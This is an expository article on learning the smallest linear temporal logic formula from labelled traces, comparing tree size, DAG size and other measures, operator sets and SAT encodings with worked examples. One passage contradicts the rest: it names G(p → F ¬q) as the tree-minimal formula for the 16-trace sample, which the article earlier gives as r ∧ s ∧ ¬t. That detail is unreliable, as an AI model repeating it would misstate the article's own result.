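# How size measures and operator sets determine the smallest temporal logic formula learned from traces

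## What does it mean to learn the smallest temporal formula from traces?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. It extends Boolean logic ("and", "or", "not") with operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until", so a short formula can state that every request eventually gets a reply. Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977, and it is now the standard notation for temporal requirements on software and hardware. Writing formulas by hand takes expertise and is error-prone, so researchers have built programs that learn them from examples. An engineer supplies recorded runs of a system (traces), sorted into good and bad, and the program searches for a formula that is true of the good runs and false of the bad ones. Many formulas usually qualify, and most of these programs search for the smallest. They follow different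 conventions for how to measure size and which operators a formula may contain.

In specification mining, engineers compare learned formulas with the intended requirements, which can expose design errors and deliberately inserted malicious code, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* (Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli, 2025). Researchers in reinforcement learning use such formulas to set tasks and rewards for agents. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues train a single policy to carry out many tasks written in LTL (*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, 2026). *Do It for HER* (2026) describes how to derive rewards from formulas in a first-order extension of LTL.

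### Traces and temporal operators

A trace records one run by listing which atomic propositions are true at each step. An atomic proposition is a basic statement, such as "the door is open". With two propositions p and q, the trace {p}{p}{q}{}{q} has five steps, numbered 0 to 4. Proposition p is true at steps 0 and 1, q is true at steps 2 and 4, and neither is true at step 3.

Formulas combine atomic propositions with the Boolean operators ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and with four temporal operators:

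- X φ ("next") is true at a step if φ is true at the following step.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from now until just before that one.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. In principle X and U suffice, because F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. On the five-step trace the operators work out as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

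| Formula | Step 0 {p} | Step 1 {p} | Step 2 {q} | Step 3 {} | Step 4 {q} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p U q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, p U q is true at step 0 because q is true at step 2 and p is true at steps 0 and 1. At step 2 it is true even though p is false, because q is already true and p is no longer needed. At step 3 it is false because p is false there and q isn't true again until step 4. Step 4 is the end of the trace, so G q is true there because q is true and no later step can make it false, while X q is false because there is no next step. Some tools, including the one presented in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025), also offer a "weak next" that is true at the last step.

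Logs are finite, and LTL over finite traces is called LTLf. A server or controller that never stops has infinite traces, and a computer can store one only if it eventually repeats. Such a trace, called a lasso, consists of a finite opening u followed by a block v that repeats forever. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, work with lassos and note that a formula's truth values repeat along with the steps, so a table with one column for each step of u and v is enough. For example, the trace {p} followed by {q}{} forever needs three columns, for steps 0, 1 and 2. Step 2 is followed by step 1, where q holds, so X q is true at step 2.

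Some formulas that differ on lassos agree on every nonempty finite trace. On the lasso just given, G(F q) is true because q keeps recurring, while F(G q) is false because q never becomes permanently true. On a nonempty finite trace, both formulas mean that q is true at the last step. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) report that after a misleading hint, their finite-trace learner returned F(G a) for the target G(F a). Among finite traces, these two formulas differ only on the empty one.

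### The learning problem

A sample consists of a finite set P of positive traces and a finite set N of negative traces, with no trace in both. A formula is consistent with the sample if it is true on every trace in P and false on every trace in N. Neider and Gavran defined the problem as computing a consistent formula of minimal size from a given sample, meaning that no smaller formula is consistent, and later work has largely kept this definition. Methods before theirs mostly relied on templates from the user or covered only a narrow part of the logic. The task differs from most statistical machine learning because the formula must classify every trace in the sample correctly.

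In a case study, Neider and Gavran applied their program to Apache ZooKeeper, a system for coordinating servers. Its nodes elect a leader by exchanging messages, and some message delays can cause them to commit to different leaders. Neider and Gavran took 20 event orderings from one such inconsistent election as positive traces and 20 from a consistent election as negative ones, with twelve atomic propositions for messages received and commitments made. The program returned ¬recv(2,1) U comm(1), which means that node 1 received nothing from node 2 before it committed. This correctly identifies where the two elections diverge. The analysis still required considerable manual work, including choosing propositions coarse enough to keep the program from returning something true but obvious.

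### Why the size needs a limit

Without a limit on size, the problem is easy and its solutions are nearly useless. Neider and Gavran give the construction. For each positive trace α and each negative trace β, find the first step at which they differ and write a formula for what α has there, with one X for each step it takes to reach it. Join these formulas by "and" over all negative traces, then join the results by "or" over all positive traces:

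⋁<sub>α∈P</sub> ⋀<sub>β∈N</sub> φ<sub>α,β</sub>

Each positive trace α satisfies its own "and" block, but no negative trace β satisfies any block, because every block contains a part φ<sub>α,β</sub> that is false on β.

A small sample shows what is wrong with the result. Let the positive traces be {p}{p}{q} and {q}{}{}, and the negative traces {p}{}{q} and {p}{p}{}. The trace {p}{p}{q} first differs from {p}{}{q} at step 1, which gives X p, and from {p}{p}{} at step 2, which gives X X q. The trace {q}{}{} differs from both negatives at step 0, where q is true. The construction yields

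(X p ∧ X X q) ∨ (q ∧ q)

with ten symbols, while p U q is consistent with the same four traces and has three. Nothing smaller than p U q will do. The traces {p}{p}{q} and {p}{}{q} have q at the same steps, so a formula that separates them must mention p. Likewise {p}{p}{q} and {p}{p}{} have p at the same steps, so the formula must mention q too, and joining two propositions takes an operator.

Now consider an unseen trace, {p}{p}{p}{q}. It satisfies p U q but not the long formula, which has memorised the step at which q happened to arrive. With more traces the long formula keeps growing, one part for every pair. This is overfitting in a very pure form. The construction does have one use, though: it proves that a consistent formula always exists, so a search through ever larger sizes must end. (The order of the connectives matters. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without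 Specifications?*, print "and" outside and "or" inside, and on the sample above that version is false on the positive trace {p}{p}{q}.)

The other reason for wanting small formulas is that people have to read them. Neider and Gavran believe that small formulas are easier to comprehend, and they use this to justify the effort of finding a smallest one. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) give the same reason in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, and add that a larger formula might fit the data better but be less useful.

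Few studies have tested whether smaller formulas are easier to read. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable and found none that had tested the claim on people. They then asked 62 participants to judge whether specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical conditions and time bounds, would guarantee a win in capture the flag. Each question had three possible answers, and participants were right 45% of the time on average. Neither the depth of a formula nor its number of symbols had a significant effect. This counts against the readability argument but does not refute it, because the specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols. Bathie and colleagues report that exhaustive search over the full logic does not get much beyond size 8, so the formulas that exact learners return are mostly smaller than those tested.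 Whether people read a formula of size 4 more reliably than one of size 8 remains open, but the argument that smaller formulas reduce overfitting does not depend on the answer.

### When several formulas are smallest

The smallest formula is not always unique. Suppose the only positive trace is {p}{q} and the only negative one is {p}{}. No single proposition separates them, since p is true at step 0 of both and q is false at step 0 of both. Adding one operator gives two formulas that do, X q and F q. They are not equivalent, because {p}{}{q} satisfies F q but not X q. Neider and Gavran point out that such ties can occur, state no preference among the tied formulas, and leave the matter to future work. Their program returns whichever one the solver finds, and a user can request others.

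Labeling more traces can break a tie. In the example, labeling {p}{}{q} settles whether to use "next" or "eventually". Roy and Huang's learner starts from a smallest consistent formula, looks for a trace on which that formula and a rival differ, and has a teacher label the trace. In one of their examples, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery, with no second pickup in between. At one point the working formula is G(pickup → F X deliver), which allows repeated pickups. The teacher rejects the trace {pickup}{pickup}{deliver}, which rules that formula out.

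In tests on 20 target formulas over unrestricted traces, the learner began with ten labelled traces and needed 6.2 more on average to rule out every rival formula. It needed an average of 0.6 more for targets of size 2 and almost 11 more for those of size 7. Conditions were favourable, since the simulated teacher never mislabelled a trace and the learner was given the target's size to within one. Even so, ten random traces were seldom enough to identify the larger targets.

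Suppose a teacher and a learner agree on a fixed list of all LTL formulas, shortest first, and the learner always returns the first formula that fits the sample. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) proves that the teacher can convey any formula with a finite sample. For each earlier formula on the list that differs in meaning from the intended one, the teacher includes a trace on which the two disagree. This sample is only guaranteed to rule out formulas that come earlier on that particular list. If the learner measures size differently, its list has a different order, and a formula that the sample doesn't rule out may come before the intended one.

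### One formula, two sizes

There are two common ways to count. Every formula has a syntax tree, with an operator at each branching point and atomic propositions at the leaves. If the same part occurs twice, the tree contains it twice. Merging the copies turns the tree into a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, in which several arrows may lead to one node. Neider and Gavran illustrate this with (p U G q) ∨ F(G q), in which G q occurs twice:

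```
Syntax tree: 8 nodes          Syntax DAG: 6 nodes

        ∨                             ∨
      /   \                         /   \
     U     F                       U     F
    / \    |                      / \   /
   p   G   G                     p    G
       |   |                          |
       q   q                          q
```

The tree on the left has eight nodes: ∨, U, F, p, two copies of G and two of q, so the formula's tree size is eight. The DAG on the right has one node for each distinct subformula: p, q, G q, p U G q, F(G q) and the whole formula, so its DAG size is six.

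A learner that can use F and G and minimises either count would not return this formula. Whenever p U G q is true, G q becomes true at some point, so F(G q) is true as well. The part before ∨ is therefore redundant, and the whole formula is equivalent to F(G q), which has three nodes both as a tree and as a DAG. The difference between the two measures matters only when the repetition can't be simplified away.

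### Two ways to search

Some learners search with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a Boolean formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. For n = 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, Neider and Gavran build a Boolean formula that can be made true exactly when some LTL formula of DAG size n is consistent with the traces. Their learner converts the first assignment the solver finds into an LTL formula, which is minimal because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size.

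The other family builds the formulas themselves, from small to large. In the basic procedure that Bathie and colleagues describe, the program starts with the atomic propositions, which have size 1, and makes each formula of size k + 1 by applying an operator to smaller formulas whose sizes add up to k. It evaluates each new formula on the sample, much as in the table above, and stops at the first consistent one. Size here means tree size. Both searches slow down sharply as formulas grow. This is expected, since Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) prove in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* that the learning problem is NP-complete when the number of binary operators is unbounded.

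Two programs can receive the same traces and each return a formula that is provably the smallest, but under different definitions of size. Roy and Huang count a negated proposition such as ¬q as one node, while Neider and Gavran count it as two. Size also depends on the available operators, since F q has two nodes if "eventually" is available and more if it must be written with "until". Which of these conventions change the formula that a learner returns?

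## When do tree size and DAG size pick different formulas?

Tree size counts a repeated subformula every time it occurs, while DAG size counts it once. This changes what a learner returns only when the smallest consistent formula under one measure is larger than another consistent formula under the other. In the 16-trace sample worked out below, the smallest formula by tree size and the smallest by DAG size disagree about every state that the sample leaves out.

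### Defining the two counts

Bordais and Neider (2025), in *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings*, define both measures for a general logic in which every operator takes at most two arguments. For LTL, with ∘ standing for any operator, tree size follows three rules:

- tree(p) = 1
- tree(∘φ) = 1 + tree(φ)
- tree(φ ∘ ψ) = 1 + tree(φ) + tree(ψ)

DAG size goes through the set of subformulas, Sub(φ):

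- Sub(p) = {p}
- Sub(∘φ) = {∘φ} ∪ Sub(φ)
- Sub(φ ∘ ψ) = {φ ∘ ψ} ∪ Sub(φ) ∪ Sub(ψ)

The DAG size of φ is the number of subformulas in the set Sub(φ), so a subformula that appears several times counts only once.

The tree size of a combined formula depends only on the sizes of its parts, while its DAG size also depends on which subformulas the parts share. For example, X p, F p and X q all have DAG size 2, but X p ∧ F p has DAG size 4 and X p ∧ X q has DAG size 5, because only the first pair shares a proposition. A program that builds large formulas from small ones can therefore compute tree size from the sizes of the parts, but it has to compare the parts themselves to compute DAG size.

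In DAG size, two subformulas count as one only if they match symbol for symbol. The two conjunctions in (p ∧ q) ∨ X(q ∧ p) mean the same thing but are written in a different order, so they count separately and the DAG size is 6. Writing p ∧ q in both places reduces the DAG size to 5, while the tree size stays at 8.

### How large the gap can get

The syntax tree can have exponentially more nodes than the DAG, as Neider and Roy point out. A simple family of formulas shows how this happens. Let f(0) be p, and let each later formula be

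f(k+1) = f(k) ∧ X f(k)

Each step puts two copies of the previous formula into the tree and adds ∧ and X, so the tree size doubles and then grows by two. The size starts at 1, so after k steps it is 3·2<sup>k</sup> − 2. The DAG keeps one copy of the previous formula and adds only two nodes per step, one for X f(k) and one for f(k+1), so its size is 2k + 1.

The formula f(k) is true when p holds at every step from 0 to k. A more natural way to write it is the nested form p ∧ X(p ∧ X(p ∧ …)), with k copies of X. Each level adds ∧, X and another p to the initial p, so the tree size is 3k + 1. The DAG represents all the copies of p with one node, so its size is again 2k + 1.

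| k | Tree size of f(k) | Tree size of the nested form | DAG size of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 94 | 16 | 11 |
| 10 | 3,070 | 31 | 21 |

The two forms have the same DAG size, so a learner that minimises DAG size may return either. If it returns f(10), the printed formula has 3,070 symbols, not counting brackets, when 31 would have been enough.

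From k = 3 on, DAG size favours a different way of writing the same condition, so the choice of measure changes the form of the formula but not which traces satisfy it. The formula (p ∧ X p) ∧ X X(p ∧ X p) is also true when p holds at steps 0 to 3. It has six distinct subformulas, one fewer than the two forms above, but its tree has 11 nodes, one more than the nested form.

Tree size is at most exponential in DAG size. Each node has at most two children, so adding a node on top of a graph can at most double the size of the unfolded tree and add one. A formula with n distinct subformulas therefore has a tree size of at most 2<sup>n</sup> − 1.

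### Why a reversed ranking is not enough

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, present a learner called ATLAS, which searches over DAGs. They warn that a formula with the smallest DAG need not have the smallest tree, and compare these two formulas:

| Formula | Tree size | DAG size |
|---|---|---|
| F p ∨ F G p | 6 | 5 |
| F G p ∨ F G p | 7 | 4 |

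The ranking does reverse, because the second formula has the bigger tree but its two halves are identical and the DAG stores them once. However, a learner that minimises either count would return neither formula, since both have smaller equivalents. If p eventually becomes permanently true, then it is eventually true, so F p ∨ F G p is equivalent to F p, which has two nodes. The other formula is equivalent to F G p, which has three. The example shows that the two counts can rank a pair of formulas differently, but it doesn't give a sample for which the smallest formula changes.

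A related example comes closer. Lutz, Neider and Roy (2022), in *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic*, let an engineer write part of a formula and leave a gap for the program to fill. One of their sketches is ? ∨ X X p. In the positive trace p is true at step 1 and nowhere else, and in the negative trace p is never true. Filling the gap with p alone fails, since p is false at steps 0 and 2 of the positive trace. Among the fillings with two nodes, ¬p and G p fail as well, but X p and F p both work:

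- F p ∨ X X p has tree size 6 and DAG size 5.
- X p ∨ X X p has tree size 6 and DAG size 4, because X p is already part of X X p.

The formulas with X p and F p have the same tree size, but the one with X p has the smaller DAG size. The choice matters because a trace on which p first becomes true at step 3 satisfies only the formula with F p. Lutz and colleagues measure size by the DAG, and they use this example to show that their faster algorithm may return the formula with F p, which is not minimal. Without the sketch, DAG size would not break the tie, because X p and F p each separate the two traces on their own and have two nodes under both measures.

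Tree size and DAG size can pick entirely different formulas only if sharing repeated subformulas saves at least two nodes. Let φ be a consistent formula with the smallest DAG size, D, for a sample. Any consistent formula with a larger DAG size has at least D + 1 distinct subformulas, and so at least D + 1 tree nodes. If the tree of φ has at most D + 1 nodes, that formula can match φ on tree size but cannot be smaller. With three distinct subformulas, sharing can save only one node, as in p ∧ X p, unless the formula joins a part to itself. The two measures can therefore pick entirely different formulas only when the smallest DAG size is at least 4.

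Joining a subformula to itself with a binary operator never helps. The formulas φ ∧ φ, φ ∨ φ and φ U φ are all equivalent to φ, and φ → φ is always true. Bordais and Neider use a more general version of this observation. If two subformulas have the same truth value at every step of every trace in the sample, one can replace the other, and the whole formula still separates the positive traces from the negative ones. If the right one is kept, the replacement removes at least one distinct subformula. So in a formula of minimal DAG size, any two distinct subformulas have different truth values at some step of some trace in the sample.

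This limits DAG size. If the traces have n stored steps in total, there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible patterns of true and false, so a smallest formula has at most 2<sup>n</sup> distinct subformulas. The bound holds for every restricted set of operators for which a consistent formula exists, so an exhaustive search can stop if it finds no consistent formula up to that size. (Bordais and Neider note that a polynomial bound holds for the full logic on lassos.) The argument does not give the same limit for tree size, because a single subformula may occur many times in the tree. Bordais and Neider say they chose DAG size because it suits this kind of proof.

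### A sample with two different minima

The following sample makes the two measures disagree outright. It has five propositions, p, q, r, s and t, and every trace repeats one state forever:

| Number of traces | Values of r, s, t | Values of p and q | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | r and s true, t false | equal (both true or both false) | positive |
| 14 | each of the other seven combinations | different (in both possible ways) | negative |

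Suppose p and q are the readings of two sensors, and r, s and t stand for "power on", "calibrated" and "fault". In the good runs, the machine is powered, calibrated and free of faults, and the sensors agree. In the bad runs, at least one of the three conditions fails, and the sensors disagree. Either difference alone separates the good runs from the bad ones.

The learner may use ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U. The candidates are:

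| Formula | Meaning | Tree size | DAG size |
|---|---|---|---|
| r ∧ s ∧ ¬t | powered, calibrated, no fault | 6 | 6 |
| (p → q) ∧ (q → p) | the sensors agree | 7 | 5 |

No subformula repeats in the first formula, so its tree size and DAG size are equal. The second formula uses p and q twice each, and the DAG merges the copies, leaving five nodes for p, q, the two implications and the whole formula. The first formula is the smallest one consistent with the sample under tree size, and the second is the smallest under DAG size.

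To prove this, we first rule out the temporal operators. On a trace that repeats one state forever, X φ, F φ and G φ have the same value as φ, and φ U ψ has the same value as ψ. Deleting these operators makes a formula smaller under both measures, so a smallest formula can use only ¬, ∧, ∨ and →.

A consistent formula must mention either both p and q, or all of r, s and t. Suppose, for example, that a formula leaves out q and t. Flipping q and t in the positive trace where p and q are true gives one of the negative traces. The formula has the same value on both traces, so it is not consistent. The same argument works for any other pair with one proposition from each group.

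The top of the formula is also restricted. Suppose the top operator joins a single proposition x to some remainder ψ. Each of the five propositions is true on some negative traces and false on others. This excludes x ∨ ψ and ψ → x, which are true whenever x is true, and x → ψ, which is true whenever x is false. That leaves x ∧ ψ, which requires x to be true on both positive traces, so x must be r or s.

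A formula that uses p and q once each, joined by a single binary operator, is true for one or three of the four combinations of their truth values, however many negations it contains. "p equals q" is true for two of the four, so no such formula can express it.

Now consider a consistent formula with at most five tree nodes. It has at most two binary operators and at most three leaves.

- If the leaves are r, s and t, the two binary operators fill the remaining places and there is no room for ¬. A formula without ¬ is true when all its propositions are true, but the traces on which r, s and t are all true are negative.
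- If p and q are the only leaves, with one binary operator, the formula would have to express "p equals q", which the count excludes.
- If there are three leaves and two of them are p and q, there is again no room for ¬, and the top operator has a single proposition on one side. The formula must then be r ∧ ψ or s ∧ ψ, where ψ joins p and q with one operator. Some negative traces have r true, with p and q differing in both possible ways, and the same goes for s. So ψ would have to express "p equals q", which is impossible.

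The minimum tree size is therefore six.

A consistent formula with at most four distinct subformulas cannot mention three propositions, because connecting them takes two binary operators, which makes five subformulas. So it mentions only p and q, has at most two operators and must express "p equals q". One binary operator is not enough. With two, the top operator either has p or q directly on one side, which the restriction on the top operator excludes, or has the same subformula on both sides, which adds nothing. The minimum DAG size is therefore five.

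Other formulas also have these minimum sizes. For example, ¬(r → (s → t)) has six tree nodes, and (p ∨ q) → (p ∧ q) has five distinct subformulas. But on traces that repeat one state, every formula of minimal tree size is equivalent to r ∧ s ∧ ¬t, and every formula of minimal DAG size is equivalent to "p equals q". So the two measures pick formulas with different meanings, whichever of the tied formulas a program returns.

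On an unseen trace where p and q are true and r is false, the sensors agree but the power is off. The DAG-minimal formula accepts this trace and the tree-minimal one rejects it. The two formulas disagree on all 16 states missing from the sample, because the sample consists of exactly the states on which they agree. A label for any missing state would show that at least one of the formulas is wrong. Without such a label, the data favour neither formula, so the size measure alone decides between them.

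The sample is contrived, because two unrelated conditions have to coincide perfectly in it and the one with the smaller DAG has to repeat its propositions. Equality is a natural candidate for that condition because, without an equality operator, a formula has to include each side twice.

### Changing the operators changes the result

This disagreement depends on having implication as an operator. Without it, "p equals q" needs a longer formula, such as (p ∧ q) ∨ ¬(p ∨ q), which has eight tree nodes and six distinct subformulas: p, q, p ∧ q, p ∨ q, ¬(p ∨ q) and the whole formula. No equivalent formula has a smaller DAG, so it ties with r ∧ s ∧ ¬t at DAG size 6, and a learner that minimises DAG size may return either. By tree size, r ∧ s ∧ ¬t is still smaller, with six nodes against eight.

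Adding an operator can also make the two measures pick the same formula. If the operator set includes "if and only if" (↔), p ↔ q has size three under both measures, because no subformula repeats. Any formula that mentions r, s and t needs at least five nodes, so p ↔ q is the smallest under both.

| Operators | Smallest by tree size | Smallest by DAG size |
|---|---|---|
| ¬, ∧, ∨, → | r ∧ s ∧ ¬t (6) | (p → q) ∧ (q → p) (5) |
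| ¬, ∧, ∨ | r ∧ s ∧ ¬t (6) | tie between the two conditions (6) |
| ¬, ∧, ∨, →, ↔ | p ↔ q (3) | p ↔ q (3) |

X, F, G and U are available in all three rows but make no difference on these traces. Existing tools differ in whether they offer implication as an operator. Lutz and colleagues list ∨, ∧ and U as their binary operators and treat → as an abbreviation, while Zhang and colleagues build formulas with → directly, as do Roy and Huang. Given these 16 traces, a tool with → as an operator and a tool without it could return different formulas even if both minimised DAG size.

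### Other ways to measure a formula

Tree size and DAG size are the most common measures, but there are others. The table applies several of them to the two formulas from the 16-trace sample.

| Measure | r ∧ s ∧ ¬t | (p → q) ∧ (q → p) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree nodes | 6 | 7 |
| Distinct subformulas | 6 | 5 |
| Edges in the DAG | 5 | 6 |
| Tree nodes, with ¬t as one leaf | 5 | 7 |
| Distinct subformulas, with ¬t as one leaf | 5 | 5 |
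| Tree nodes, with ¬ costing 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Operators in the tree | 3 | 3 |
| Leaves of the tree | 3 | 4 |
| Temporal depth | 0 | 0 |

ATLAS stores formulas as DAGs, but by default it minimises the number of edges between parents and children rather than the number of nodes. Each distinct binary operator node normally contributes two edges, each unary operator node contributes one, and propositions contribute none. The double implication has three binary operators and so six edges, while r ∧ s ∧ ¬t has five. On this sample, minimising edges therefore picks r ∧ s ∧ ¬t, as minimising tree size does.

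Zhang and colleagues also offer a constraint that stops the program from reusing any subformula larger than a proposition. Each use of a subformula then has its own edge, so the number of edges is exactly the tree size minus one. Users can turn on this constraint to find the smallest tree.

Roy and Huang count a negated proposition as a single leaf, so G(p → F ¬q), the tree-minimal formula for the 16-trace sample, has size 5 instead of 6. The double implication contains no negation, so its size doesn't change. A learner that combined this convention with DAG size would find the two formulas tied at 5. Roy and Huang use tree size instead, which their SAT encoding enforces by giving every node except the root exactly one parent.

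**Weighted operators.** A learner can also give each operator its own weight and add up the weights over the tree. Tree size is the special case in which every node has weight 1. Raising an operator's weight makes the learner less likely to use it. If negation has weight 3 and everything else has weight 1, r ∧ s ∧ ¬t has a total weight of 8, so the learner picks the double implication, which has a total of 7. If negation has weight 2, the two formulas tie.

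Bathie and colleagues use weights differently. Their program first builds all formulas up to a fixed size, then joins them using only ∧ and ∨. Each of these initial formulas has a weight, and joining two formulas produces one whose weight is the sum of theirs plus one. A formula that appears twice in the result therefore counts twice, as under tree size.

Size can also be measured by **counting only operators**. The system in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) takes the first match from a prepared list of Boolean formulas in a fixed order, which in effect selects the matching formula with the fewest operators. This count treats unary and binary operators alike, whereas a tree with u unary and b binary operators has 1 + u + 2b nodes. For example, X X p and p ∧ q both have three tree nodes, but the first has two operators and the second has one.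 The two formulas for the 16-trace sample have three operators each, so they tie on this measure.

*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* counts the tree's leaves and its "eventually"-type operators to control the length of examples, not to choose a formula. For formulas built from ∧, ∨, the constants and a variant of "eventually", the examples the paper constructs are no longer than the tree size. The proof gives no comparable bound in terms of distinct subformulas, because the number of leaves can be exponential in the DAG size.

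**Temporal depth** is the largest number of temporal operators on any path from the root to a leaf. For example, G(p → F ¬q) has temporal depth 2. Merging repeated subformulas does not change the paths, so the tree and the DAG have the same depth. Roy and Huang's learner searches formulas of at most a given size and depth.

A cap on depth can leave a sample with no consistent formula. Suppose the positive trace alternates between {p} and {} forever, and the negative trace is {p}{}{p} followed by {} forever. The formula G F p, which has three nodes and depth 2, separates them. No formula of depth 1 can separate them, whatever its size, because the traces begin with the same two states and contain the same set of states.

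**Strength.** When a sample has no negative traces, the smallest consistent formula is "true", which is useless. For this case, Neider and Roy describe a learner that takes a size limit and looks for a formula within it that allows as little behaviour as possible. The formula must be true on all the positive traces, and no other formula within the limit that is also true on them may imply it.

ATLAS also lets a user rank several objectives, so closeness to an existing formula can come before size. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that must reach a green region and avoid a red one, written F(green) ∧ G(¬red). The designer then wants the arm to visit a blue region as well. Given labelled runs, ATLAS first keeps as many edges of the old formula as it can, then minimises size. It returns F(green) ∧ G(¬red) ∧ F(blue).

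## Why do SAT-based learners count shared subformulas once?

Most solver-based learners describe a formula as a list of numbered nodes, in which each operator points to its arguments by number. Two operators can point to the same node, so a subformula that appears twice in the formula needs only one entry in the list. The length of the list therefore counts distinct subformulas. To count every occurrence, a learner needs extra constraints that forbid sharing.

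### Encoding the graph

For a given size n, Neider and Gavran describe the unknown formula with three kinds of Boolean variables:

- x(i,λ) is true if node i has the label λ, which is an atomic proposition or one of the eight operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U.
- l(i,j) is true if node j is the left child of node i.
- r(i,j) is true if node j is the right child of node i.

Node n is the root, and children always have lower numbers than their parents, which rules out cycles. Every node must have exactly one label, and node 1 must be a proposition. Every node from 2 on must have exactly one left child and exactly one right child. The program ignores the right child of a unary operator and both children of a proposition. For the left child of node i, the constraint is

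(⋁<sub>j<i</sub> l(i,j)) ∧ ⋀<sub>j<j′<i</sub> (¬l(i,j) ∨ ¬l(i,j′))

This gives each parent a single left child. No constraint gives each child a single parent. The formula (p U G q) ∨ F(G q), which has eight tree nodes, therefore fits into six numbered nodes:

| Node | Label | Left child | Right child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ∨ | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | U | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | F | 3 | |
| 3 | G | 1 | |
| 2 | p | | |
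| 1 | q | | |

Node 3, which stands for G q, is a child of both node 5 and node 4.

A solution with n nodes gives a formula with at most n distinct subformulas. It can have fewer because the constraints allow two nodes to carry the same subformula, or a node to have no parent and play no part in the result. Neider and Gavran state in a lemma that any solution for n yields a formula of size exactly n, but the constraints as printed don't guarantee this. Their learner still returns a minimal formula, because the search would already have stopped at a smaller number if the formula had fewer than n distinct subformulas.

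### Checking the formula on the traces

For every node i, every trace and every stored step t, a further variable y(i,t) records whether the subformula at node i is true at that step. Constraints on these variables encode the meaning of each label. If node i is the proposition p, y(i,t) is true exactly at the steps where the trace contains p. If node i is a conjunction with children j and k, y(i,t) must equal y(j,t) ∧ y(k,t). If node i is X with child j, y(i,t) must equal y(j,t+1), except at the last stored step of a lasso, where it must equal the value of node j at the start of the loop. The root must be true at step 0 of every positive trace and false at step 0 of every negative one.

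A subformula's truth values depend on the trace and the step, not on where the subformula occurs in the formula. One row of y variables therefore serves all the parents of a node. With this sharing, the formula f(10) from the previous section needs 21 rows for each trace, while its tree would need 3,070.

"Until" has the longest constraint. Let |u| be the length of a lasso's opening and |uv| the length of the opening and one pass through the loop. If node i has the label U, left child j and right child k, then for every step t in the opening

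y(i,t) ↔ ⋁<sub>t≤t′<|uv|</sub> [ y(k,t′) ∧ ⋀<sub>t≤s<t′</sub> y(j,s) ]

and for every step t in the loop

y(i,t) ↔ ⋁<sub>|u|≤t′<|uv|</sub> [ y(k,t′) ∧ ⋀<sub>s∈B(t,t′)</sub> y(j,s) ]

Both lines require a step t′ at which the right side is true, with the left side true at every step on the way there. In the loop, the way from t to t′ may pass the end and start again from the beginning, so B(t,t′) has two cases:

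- If t ≤ t′, it contains the steps from t to t′ − 1.
- If t > t′, it contains the steps from t to the end of the loop and those from the start of the loop to t′ − 1.

Take the trace {p} followed by {q}{} forever. At step 1, q is true, so t′ = t = 1 works, B is empty and p U q is true. At step 2, the next q comes after a return to step 1, but p is false at step 2, so p U q is false. (Neider and Gavran's printed definition puts t = t′ in the second case. B would then be the whole loop, and p U q would wrongly be false at step 1.)

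The complete Boolean formula has on the order of n² + n|S| variables, where |S| is the total number of stored steps in the sample. Its length grows with n³ and with the cube of each trace's length. Both cubes come from the constraint for "until", which ranges over three nodes (i, j and k) and three steps (t, t′ and s).

### One small sample, size by size

Let the positive trace be {p}{p}{} and the negative traces {p}{}{} and {}{p}{}, with p as the only proposition. These traces are finite, so X is false at the last step.

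For n = 1, the only node must be p. But p is true at step 0 of the negative trace {p}{}{}, where the root has to be false, so the Boolean formula has no solution.

For n = 2, node 1 is again p. Node 2 can have any of nine labels, and its only possible child is node 1. None of the nine works:

- p, p ∧ p, p ∨ p and p U p all accept {p}{}{}.
- X p accepts {}{p}{}.
- F p and p → p accept all three traces.
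- ¬p and G p reject the positive trace.

For n = 3, the solver finds p ∧ X p. The last three columns give the y values at steps 0, 1 and 2:

| Node | Label | Children | {p}{p}{} (positive) | {p}{}{} (negative) | {}{p}{} (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | X | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | ∧ | 1 and 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Node 1 has two parents. The only other formula of this size that separates the traces is X p ∧ p, which swaps the two sides. Both have four tree nodes, so a learner that counts tree nodes has to search up to size 4.

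The Boolean formula for n = 3 uses 60 variables: 27 for labels, 3 for left children, 3 for right children and 27 for truth values.

### What an extra operator costs

Each added operator requires one more label per node and one more family of constraints. Adding weak until would raise the count above from 60 variables to 63. Its constraint is the one for "until", but it also allows the case where the left side is true from step t onwards. Neider and Gavran note that weak until and two forms of release are easy to add in this way.

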